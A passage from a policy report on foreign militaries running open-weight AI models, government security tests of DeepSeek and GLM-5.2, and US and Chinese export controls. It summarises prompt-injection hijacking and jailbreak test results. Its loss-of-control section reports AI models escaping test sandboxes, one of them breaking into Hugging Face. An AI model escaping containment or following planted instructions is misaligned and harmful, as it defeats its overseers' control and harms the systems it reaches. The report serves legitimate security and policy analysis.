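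The developer also no longer fixes the military's copy of the model. The military has to download and test each fix itself, and until it does, an enemy can download the same weights and look for ways to exploit the unfixed flaw. If the model does something alarming, the developer will hear about it only if the military reports it.

### What the military gains

The most obvious gain is secrecy, because the questions military planners ask a model can reveal their plans. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the AI commentator Zvi (2026), reports that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries to the version of Claude on classified American networks. When a military runs downloaded weights itself, only its own staff need to see the queries.

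A military that runs an open-weight model also keeps the copy it has tested, whereas a vendor may replace a hosted model with one that behaves differently. A dispute with the developer, like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, cannot cut off the military's access.

Government testers can also download an open model and examine it without asking the developer. CAISI did this, and its published results are the best evidence on how safe these models are to run.

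### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its results show roughly how the models would behave for a military that downloaded them.

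The finding on agent hijacking should worry a military most. An agent is a model that can act through tools such as email, and an attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in the material it reads. R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

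Intelligence staff are unusually exposed to this attack because much of what they read was written by the enemy. Cutting the network off from the internet would stop a hijacked agent from sending passwords out, but a sentence hidden in a captured document could still make the agent leave an enemy unit out of its summary.

CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's refusals, and R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An army that wants direct answers about weapons might see this as an advantage. A military has much more reason to care about resistance to hijacking, which protects the user, than about refusals, which mainly protect other people from the user.

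The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI plan had ordered CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that American AI "dominates". The evaluation also doesn't show that publishing weights makes a model insecure, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, and NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models.

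CAISI's results came more than eight months after R1's release. By then, a PLA hospital had been using a distilled version of R1 for about half a year, so any testing it did before adopting the model could not have relied on CAISI's findings.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 more quickly, publishing its results on 17 July, a month after Zhipu released the weights. GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek.

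CAISI tested how easily each model could be hijacked by having it work as an agent in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and situation, CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks tailored to one model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the American closed ones, though this test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The tests differ too much from those of 2025 for a numerical comparison, but they show that an open-weight model isn't necessarily easy to hijack.

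GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how requests were framed. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which don't state a criminal purpose, with up to 300 messages for each. The FBI found the same weakness in DeepSeek's Flash models. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

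On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right.

In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, and the open models with no filters added, as they would run on a military's own server. Some of the difference therefore comes from the missing filters. A military could build its own filters, but the results show how the open models behave without any. CAISI left the models' trained refusals intact in all the tests, and it calls the results a lower bound on misuse because anyone who hosts an open model can remove those refusals.

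### Closed models under contract

A military may give up less than it seems by downloading a model, because a vendor's oversight of a military customer may be weak. Most of what the public knows about that oversight comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit by The Intercept. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted paperwork on deals made in July 2025. Under these deals, worth up to $200 million each, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build military prototypes. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon. Engineers that close to the customer see far more than Zhipu sees of a PLA unit, but the military is paying them to make the product work, not to supervise its use.

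An amended OpenAI contract labelled P00003 includes a request for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say no executed contract contains the phrase. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company rejected it in a draft and the Pentagon agreed to remove it, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

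There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. On 6 February both sides signed a separate paper that indicates OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Still, a clerk could have released the wrong version, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

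Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the phrase. The request is not sinister in itself, and it resembles what Scale AI did with Llama. But Scale could retrain the weights itself, while the Pentagon had to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI did reject the wording, it used its position as the developer to limit what a military customer got, which no developer can do once its weights are public.

According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company keeps its cleared staff involved and also supplies its models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safeguards, and not on devices in the field. Anthropic had similar arrangements. According to Zvi, Anthropic's military version of Claude had trained refusals and separate filters that could block a request or flag it for later analysis. Zvi could not establish whether the contract guaranteed Anthropic's monitoring or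 the Pentagon merely allowed it.

| Function | Downloaded weights | Closed model on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The military can remove them | The developer decides, under pressure from its customer |
| Monitoring | Only the military's own | The developer's filters and cleared staff |
| Updates | The military fetches and tests them | The developer supplies them |
| Incident reports | Only if the military volunteers them | Cleared staff may find out but cannot publish secrets |
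| Cutting off access | Impossible | The developer can withhold new versions or decline to renew |

A contract gives the developer more oversight, mostly by letting it see how the military uses its model, but it is much less effective at letting the developer stop a use. Anthropic knew enough to object to a possible operation, and the Pentagon moved its work to other vendors.

Keeping weights private may add even less oversight in China, because it adds oversight only where the developer is in a position to disagree with its government. If the PLA bought a closed model for an isolated network, the Chinese developer would be much less able than Anthropic to refuse a request or sue over the consequences.

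### Loss of control

These facts also bear on the worry that an AI system might act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Open weights seem to make this less likely to surprise people in some ways and more likely in others.

The reassuring argument is that militaries using open weights run models months behind the frontier, so a laboratory should be the first to encounter any new ability that makes AI hard to control. The laboratory can then warn others or keep the weights private.

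Events in 2026 support part of this. In July, OpenAI's own models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*), so no army had to discover that behaviour for itself. Chinese developers have also begun to act before release. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent cut the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen. They link these changes to a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports. A military could try to train the missing skills back in, but that takes far more work than removing refusals.

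But the laboratory where something first happens may not be the first to notice it. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed only days later that its models were responsible. The laboratories' lead is also short. In August the security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, which is publicly available, had got out of a test environment developed by UK AISI, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. On cyber skills, UK AISI warned that defenders have only "a short window to prepare", as quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*.

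A model's behaviour also depends on what its users build around it. UK AISI described an evaluation of closed models involving access to the software platform GitHub as the clearest real-world sign it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception. The evaluation allowed internet access and ran with the developers' cyber filters switched off, and AISI stressed that the public cannot get the models in that form. A downloaded model never has those filters. If a military also connects it to other systems and trains away its refusals, the military is running a combination that the developer may never have tested. Such a combination can be dangerous even without a frontier model, as Russia's V2U drone shows.

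The follower argument fails for agencies with early access to closed models, as the NSA had with Mythos, because a dangerous new ability could reach them before any open-weight model has it.

One concern is that open weights let capable models run unobserved in many more places. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, though this count includes small and duplicate models, and few users can run the strongest ones.

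"Unobserved" is the weaker part of the claim, because a military can log everything its model does, and on an isolated network a model that misbehaves cannot reach the outside world as OpenAI's did. There is no public evidence on whether units actually read those logs. Outsiders, however, lose the warning that a model is misbehaving. Security companies found the ARTEX attacks because the victims were their customers, but no such company monitors the inside of a PLA network. If an agent built on GLM-5.3 ignored its orders during an exercise there, Zhipu would not hear about it and could not correct the next version, and every other army running the same weights would have to find the fault for itself.

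## How the US government has judged the security risk of open weights

Once a military is running downloaded weights on its own network, nobody outside can intervene, so the last chance to do so is before the developer publishes them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of the risks and benefits of publishing weights and of how the government should respond. Officials and members of Congress have since addressed the subject in five main documents, and American developers have remained free to publish weights. In 2024 officials feared that American models would strengthen China's armed forces, but by 2026 they mostly feared that Americans would come to depend on Chinese models.

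| Date | Document | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | NTIA report | Should the government restrict the publication of powerful models' weights? | Not yet, but watch the risks and be ready to act |
| January 2025 | Commerce Department export rule | Which chips and weights need an export licence? | The most powerful closed weights do, and published weights do not |
| July 2025 | White House AI Action Plan | How can the United States lead in AI? | Encourage American open models, among many other steps |
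| September 2026 | Advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | How do Chinese developers obtain American capabilities? | By distillation on an industrial scale |
| November 2026 | House joint report | Why do American companies use Chinese open models, and what are the dangers? | Keep them out of government systems and build an American alternative |

### The NTIA's review

Biden's order covered general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously endanger security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and based its report largely on them.

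The agency saw two ways open weights could help a hostile military. The models cost little and run without a network connection, so they are easy to build into military and intelligence systems, where the developer can't monitor them. The agency listed target recognition, signal jamming, combat simulation and drone swarms as possible uses. Open weights also spare a country the expense of training a model, which weakens American chip export controls. This mattered more in 2024 than it does now, because many American open models were then better than most closed models made elsewhere.

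OpenAI told the NTIA that it had caught state-linked hackers using ChatGPT and disrupted their work, which it could do partly because its model was closed. The NTIA noted that the hackers' use of ChatGPT also suggests adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. It concluded that nobody knew how much open weights added to a foreign military's research. For open models in general, it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

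The review's list of military uses turned out to be good. Within three months, Chinese arms manufacturers had published papers on using Llama 2 for radar jamming and simulated troops. But the review left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it missed the vision models that run on drones. Russia's V2U, the weapon using an open model that comes closest to choosing its own targets, apparently runs a vision model with fewer than 150 million parameters.

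Waiting for evidence is risky because publishing a model's weights can't be undone. The NTIA acknowledged that proof of a danger might arrive only after developers had released the models that caused it. It proposed measuring how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones, and watching the closed models for early warnings, since open models would probably match them "within months or years".

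Events in 2026 tested this idea. In April, Mythos Preview showed how well an AI model could build exploits, and GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, came close to it on that task between four and five months later. The warning came in time, but no American restriction on publishing could have stopped GLM-5.3's release. The agency had foreseen this problem too, writing that the risks would persist whatever the United States did if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them.

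### The marginal-risk test

The NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the danger that publication adds to what people could do anyway. It counted a danger only if it met all three of these conditions:

- It is greater when the weights are public than when the same model is closed.
- It is greater than the danger from other technology, such as search engines, or from much smaller AI models.
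- It is greater than the danger from weights that developers have already published.

By the NTIA's test, an American company would add close to zero marginal risk by publishing a model exactly as good as GLM-5.3 at every task. A PLA cyber unit that wants help building exploits can already download GLM-5.3, so keeping the American model private would deny the unit nothing. This holds even though the model would help the unit more than a search engine would, and even though publishing is riskier than selling access, because a company that sells access might spot the unit's requests and close its account.

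That answer depends heavily on the words "exactly as good at every task". The table changes one assumption at a time.

| American model | What the unit can already download | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Equals GLM-5.3 at every task | GLM-5.3 | Almost nothing |
| Equals GLM-5.3 on average but builds exploits better | GLM-5.3 | The extra exploit skill, until another open model catches up |
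| Equals GLM-5.3 but runs on one graphics card | GLM-5.3, which needs a server | Use by units that have no server |
| Equals Mythos Preview, published in April 2026 | Weaker models only | A head start of four to five months in building exploits |

The last row covers the case where the new model is the best available. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights instead of restricting access, any cyber unit could have had that exploit skill in April, before GLM-5.3 existed. The head start would have been longer for cyber skills in which GLM-5.3 still trails. Publishing the weights might also have brought the next open model sooner, since Chinese developers could have studied them and trained them further. Some PLA buyers asked for DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, so a lead of several months would have been long enough for a military to use.

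Equally capable models may also differ in ways that matter to soldiers. CAISI's tests showed that open models vary a lot in how easily an attacker can hijack them. A foreign military would gain something from an American model that was no more capable than GLM-5.3 but harder to hijack.

The baseline could also change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. The American release would then soon become the strongest one available to an armed group or a third country's army. It would matter less to the PLA, which could still get Chinese models at home.

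Applying the test to one release at a time misses the combined effect of many releases. If ten companies in turn each publish a model one month ahead of the best public one, each release adds little, but together they advance public capability by ten months. The NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one, but it gave no method for adding up these small advances.

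Marginal risk is also the wrong measure for a defender. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do, and not just by how far they trail American ones. A hacker attacking a bank with GLM-5.3 is just as dangerous if a similar model was already public. Marginal risk helps a government decide whether to let a company publish a model, while CNAS's absolute measure helps it decide how much to spend on defence. Since 2024, open models have become more dangerous, but the marginal risk of publishing an American one has fallen because Chinese developers have usually published something stronger first.

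### The export rule and the Action Plan

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule. It mostly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or arithmetic steps. That threshold was about twice what the largest models of the time had used, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, said on a podcast by Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that no public model had yet reached it.

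The rule did not cover published weights. Export law already treated information as "published" once the public could get it without limits on sharing it, and the rule applied the same principle to weights. A company could therefore need a licence to store a powerful model on a server abroad but not to post the same model publicly.

The exemption has some logic. Gradient Flow's *Navigating Washington’s New Frontier on AI Controls* reads it as an admission that curbs on closed weights achieve little once equally capable open models exist. That is the NTIA's third condition applied to exports. But this condition only justifies exempting a model if something as good is already public, and it weighs against exempting a company that publishes the best model in the world, which the rule also did. The gap did little harm in practice, because the leading American companies kept their strongest models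 closed for commercial reasons.

The exemption could have encouraged developers to publish their weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule covered weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips unless the developer published them. A country in the rule's middle tier, which faced limits on chips, could therefore free its models from American control by publishing their weights.

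Nobody found out whether this would happen, because in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended the countries in the middle tier. It did not cite open weights as a reason. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, recorded in June 2026, the former State Department and White House official Chris McGuire said that the government was still not enforcing the rule's controls on models.

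By April 2025, the argument had turned towards promoting American open models. At a House hearing on DeepSeek that month (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, in *Transcript*), Representative Jay Obernolte warned that if China overtook the United States in open-weight models, leadership in the world's AI infrastructure could pass to the Chinese Communist Party. Reports that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models reassured him, because they suggested that China still relied on American work.

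The White House made a similar argument in its AI Action Plan that July. It reasoned that open models had strategic value because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide, so the United States needed leading ones of its own. The White House left the decision to publish with each developer and asked agencies to make open development easier, partly by improving access to computing power for start-ups and universities. The plan's passage on open models contained nothing like the NTIA's test for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. The case for promoting open models is strongest when equally capable Chinese models are already public, as they were in July 2025.

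### From arming China to depending on it

The older fear that American weights would strengthen China's military was based on real cases, such as ChatBIT and the arms manufacturers' simulations. But these were research projects, and none is known to have reached a military unit. The fear became much weaker once the strongest open models were Chinese. The PLA requested DeepSeek and Qwen in purchase notices from 2025 and 2026.

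The newer fear is based on usage figures. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the House report cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that other developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

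Price accounts for much of this. According to Uren, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The House committees warned that the OpenRouter figure may badly understate Chinese models' share, because it leaves out companies that run downloaded weights themselves. The figure could also overstate that share, because developers use OpenRouter to compare models and prices, while large companies with OpenAI or Google contracts send requests directly to those providers and don't appear in the data. Nobody seems to have measured the share for the whole American economy.

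It is also not obvious why using a foreign model is a military problem. A downloaded model sends no data to China unless someone builds software around it that does. The remaining risks are hidden behaviour in the weights, which testers may miss, and dependence on the developer for later versions. Sharma (2026) argues for a version of the second risk in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. She compares the free models with the strategy of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, because their developers give the weights away, sell products around them, and keep the customers who come to depend on those products. The Pentagon is most likely to be exposed indirectly. A contractor could write military software with a programming tool built on a Chinese model, and the Pentagon might not know.

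The joint advisory of 8 September 2026 links the two fears. In its title, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accuse Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The White House had made a similar accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation let foreign developers appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

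The agencies examined how Chinese developers train their models and did not set out to judge open release. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to MeriTalk, they said the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

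The quantities support part of that judgement. Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges is about a thousand tokens per exchange, the length of a long answer. Even divided among six companies, a few million answers is several times what LMSYS used to turn Llama into Vicuna, and would be plenty for post-training. But pre-training takes trillions of tokens, so most of a Chinese model's general ability must come from elsewhere. "Core" may fit the skills that put these models near the frontier, but it probably exaggerates the answers' contribution to the models as a whole.

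If the agencies are right, banning American companies from publishing model weights would not keep American capability from the PLA, because the PLA can download Chinese models trained on the outputs of American ones.

### The House report and its critics

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation on 29 April 2026, citing concern about cheap Chinese models and the distillation used to build them (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). They also sought to assess whether American open-weight strategy spared companies from choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026)). They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and received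 classified briefings.

The chairmen based their case on the US experience with Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that AI models will be harder to remove than equipment, because companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also cite Chinese state researchers who described cheap exports as a way to bind foreign customers to Chinese technology.

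The committees made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A government order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The committees also proposed a national initiative for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

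That last phrase presumably means distillation with permission, in which American open models would learn from the best closed ones. The Chinese developers allegedly do this without permission. The PLA could also download whatever the initiative published. By the NTIA's test, this would add little risk if the American models only matched the Chinese ones, but more if the initiative made them clearly better.

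Uren, writing for Lawfare, liked the initiative but called the committees' account of specific risks "a bit handwavy". The committees wrote that ordinary security tests might not detect problems in Chinese models, and he replied that this is presumably true of any AI system. He also found that the companies were already careful. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks model files for tampering. Uren thought the larger risk was that American laboratories would lose to cheaper models that are good enough. His criticism seems fair, because even if the classified annex contains evidence of hidden faults, companies deciding whether to drop a model can't read it.

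In a June 2026 review of seven Chinese developers, CNAS wrote that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure comes from CAISI's 2025 tests and describes a single model. GLM-5.2 did much better in July, so the weakness was real but not a property of Chinese models in general.

The Huawei comparison also has limits. Huawei could maintain and update its equipment after selling it, whereas a Chinese developer has no connection to a downloaded model unless the user creates one. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", which suggests that at least one company heavily dependent on them thinks it can switch. The committees would reply that tracing and replacing a model can take months, and that Chinese developers have begun to demand separate agreements from some large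 commercial users. But new terms can only govern new versions, so a company that already has the weights can keep running them under the old licence.

The committees made a narrower and better argument about GLM-5.3's cyber skill, since the model can build exploits and anyone can remove its safeguards. But stopping American companies from using it would not protect them from attackers who do. Doing so might also leave defenders worse off, since some may need a Chinese model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security itself acknowledged that cyber defenders should not have to choose between restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

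### What export controls can still reach

The government can cut off a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Lawfare). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with added safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions (*Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, National Law Review).

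Another Lawfare article called the June order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. McGuire disagreed, since the 2025 rule had controlled weights. The 2025 rule came first but was never enforced, while the June order took effect within hours.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order and advertised that anyone could run it without regard to borders. Zhipu must have trained the model long before the order, though the Lawfare article described the release as the market's reply. The episode gave foreign customers a reason to prefer weights that Washington could not switch off. At the G7 summit that month, French President Macron warned that such shutdowns would hurt American AI companies as well as their customers.

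No order could do to GLM-5.2 what the June letter did to Fable 5. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls then work only "at the right chokepoints". Some of these come before publication, when the government could require a licence to publish the most capable models. This would be the only direct control on American weights, but it would not bind foreign developers, and American ones might challenge it in court as a restriction on speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) describes the law on this point as unclear and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections from the start.

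After a model's weights are published, the US government can still control American companies that host the model, contractors that use it and agencies that buy it, and it can punish the developer. None of these measures affects a PLA unit that has already copied the weights. Punishing developers has not prevented releases either. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3, it was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to export American technology to it.

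The unit still needs chips to run the model, which is the main argument for controlling chips instead of weights. Files are easy to copy, but chips have to be manufactured, and few companies can make the best ones. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* concludes that the United States and its allies still control the important chokepoints. It supports one bill that would require licences for sales of advanced chips to countries of concern, and another that would tie export limits to what China can produce itself.

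Chip controls probably do more to delay new models than to stop militaries from using existing ones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but five Nvidia H100s can hold a compressed copy of GLM-5.3. When a PLA laboratory sought H100s in 2025 to run DeepSeek and Qwen, it asked for only sixteen, which are much easier to smuggle than several thousand. Drones need even less computing power, and Russia has fitted consumer-grade Nvidia modules to its V2U drone. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department moved to prevent in November 2026.

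Open weights weaken chip controls further, as the NTIA noted. An article in the security law forum Just Security accepts that controls still delay rivals and protect sensitive military technology, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI because developers all over the world improve and share open models.

Delay may still be worthwhile. If chip controls left the best Chinese open models a year behind the frontier instead of six months, an army that relied on them would be another six months behind. American companies might then have the strongest open models again, as they did in 2024, and each new release would carry more marginal risk than it does today.

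## China's draft export controls and the US limits on overseas computing

An order from the Chinese government could have stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.2, but one from the US government could not. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the strongest Chinese models. In November, the United States restricted the overseas computing power that some Chinese laboratories rent to train new models. Both measures could leave foreign militaries with fewer strong models to download.

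### Why the laboratories published their weights

By publishing weights, Chinese developers gained users they would otherwise have struggled to win. Luong, writing for the congressional commission on China, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. Young companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax became known through popular free models, which helped them hire staff and raise money. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day.

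Publishing their models also suited companies that were short of computing power. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion by one estimate and $98 billion by another. Chinese laboratories can save on pre-training by refining each other's published models. They probably give up less income by publishing than American companies would, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

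The Chinese state encouraged open release. Its 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and several local governments have since paid for open-source AI projects. Officials wanted the whole economy to use AI without depending on foreign software. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity. If it was necessity, laboratories have less reason to keep releasing their best models for free once they have won customers. Nothing in Luong's account suggests that anyone published weights to help foreign armies, which benefited from a policy meant for factories and software companies.

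### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the country's technology export catalogue. The catalogue lists technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Of the 23 additions that concern AI, the draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

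One of the licensed items covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and training methods. A model falls under it if it meets any one of these thresholds:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) compared Chinese models with the first two thresholds, using estimates by Epoch AI. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had more than two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Neither threshold would have covered the Chinese models that hackers used in the ARTEX attacks, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's.

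The draft does not name the rankings that count toward its ranking test, so a place in the top ten for a narrow skill, training efficiency or the number of requests worldwide might be enough to bring a model under the controls. One of DeepSeek's cheaper models could therefore qualify on popularity alone.

A developer can also stay below the parameter threshold through its choice of architecture. Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November with about 750 billion parameters. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) explains that the model passes text through 28 of its layers twice, which adds processing without adding parameters. Zhipu claims that it performs like a model with two to three trillion parameters. There is no sign that Zhipu chose the design to avoid the rule, and the ranking test would still apply.

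Two of the proposed bans directly concern military use. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's briefing, lists AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking defence systems, critical infrastructure or core government systems. It also lists high-performance agents used in such settings. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, describes these agents as ones that "serve" national defence, which suggests that Beijing wants to keep agents built for its own forces at home. The ban on agents would probably not apply to a foreign army that downloads a general model and builds its own.

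### What would count as an export

Whether a company needs a licence would depend on how the model reaches the foreign user.

| Route to a foreign user | Treatment of a licensed model under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Small version on a phone or laptop | Outside the controls |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | An export, but automatic approval may be available |
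| Delivery of weights to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
| First publication of the weights | Automatic approval promised, procedure unsettled |
| Weights already published | Exempt |

The draft leaves unclear whether a developer needs approval to publish a model for the first time, which is the question that matters most to foreign militaries. Akin reports that AI technology is exempt once it has entered the public domain, for example through open-source release, so a developer might argue that publishing a model exempts it at once. But *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson promised to approve open-source applications immediately on filing, which would be pointless if nobody had to apply. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied that it was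 unclear what this would mean in practice.

Even if approval were automatic, officials would learn which model was about to become public and could object. The US rule of January 2025 had no such step for published weights.

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue replaces the draft. Companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects the last case with Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Beijing had the deal reversed. The registration form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to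 open-source releases.

China's commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). It is hard to accept that the revision is routine, because it comes with an interim registration system and ChinaTalk found no earlier draft that did.

The comment period closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as proposals.

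### Developers hold back

Several Chinese developers became more cautious in the weeks after the announcement. Ding and Anderson linked the draft to the reduced cyber abilities of Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and to Alibaba not releasing the weights of its newest Qwen model. Then Zhipu released GLM-5.4 only to subscribers and promised to publish the weights once it finished strengthening the model's safety. It gave no date, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

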